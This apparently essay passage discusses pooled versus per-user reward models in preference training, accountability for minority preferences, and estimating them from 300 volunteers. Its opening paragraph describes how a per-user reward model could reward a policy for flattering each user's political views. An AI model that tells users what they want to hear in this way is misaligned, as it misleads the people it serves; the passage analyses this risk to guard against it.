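Suppose Ana and Ben hold opposite views on immigration, and each prefers responses that agree with them. If their prompts don't reveal their views, these preferences tend to cancel out in a pooled model, but a user-level model could learn which side each person is on and reward the policy for taking it. Pooling therefore removes one way for a system to learn what users want to hear. A pooled model could still reward flattery when the prompt includes text about a user's politics, and people often state their opinions when they ask a question.

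Truth and safety may need a shared standard, as Shirali and colleagues also suggest. A developer could therefore let users' weights affect length and tone but not factual claims. To do this, the developer must know what each learned feature measures, which is difficult when the features have no names. Anthropic's default of not remembering politics and religion is a simpler limit of the same kind.

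Pooling everyone's comparisons creates a different accountability problem. Unless the developer records which comparisons came from the same person, it can't tell how many people's preferences consistently conflict with the model's scores. Even with those records, it needs some background information to learn whether those people share a country, a religion or anything else.

A developer could find out without tracking every user by asking 300 volunteers for repeated comparisons. If the volunteers resemble its users and make enough comparisons to show their preferences clearly, it could estimate the size of a 10% minority with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. It could then publish how many people its choices went against and on which subjects, delete the codes and still release one policy for everyone.
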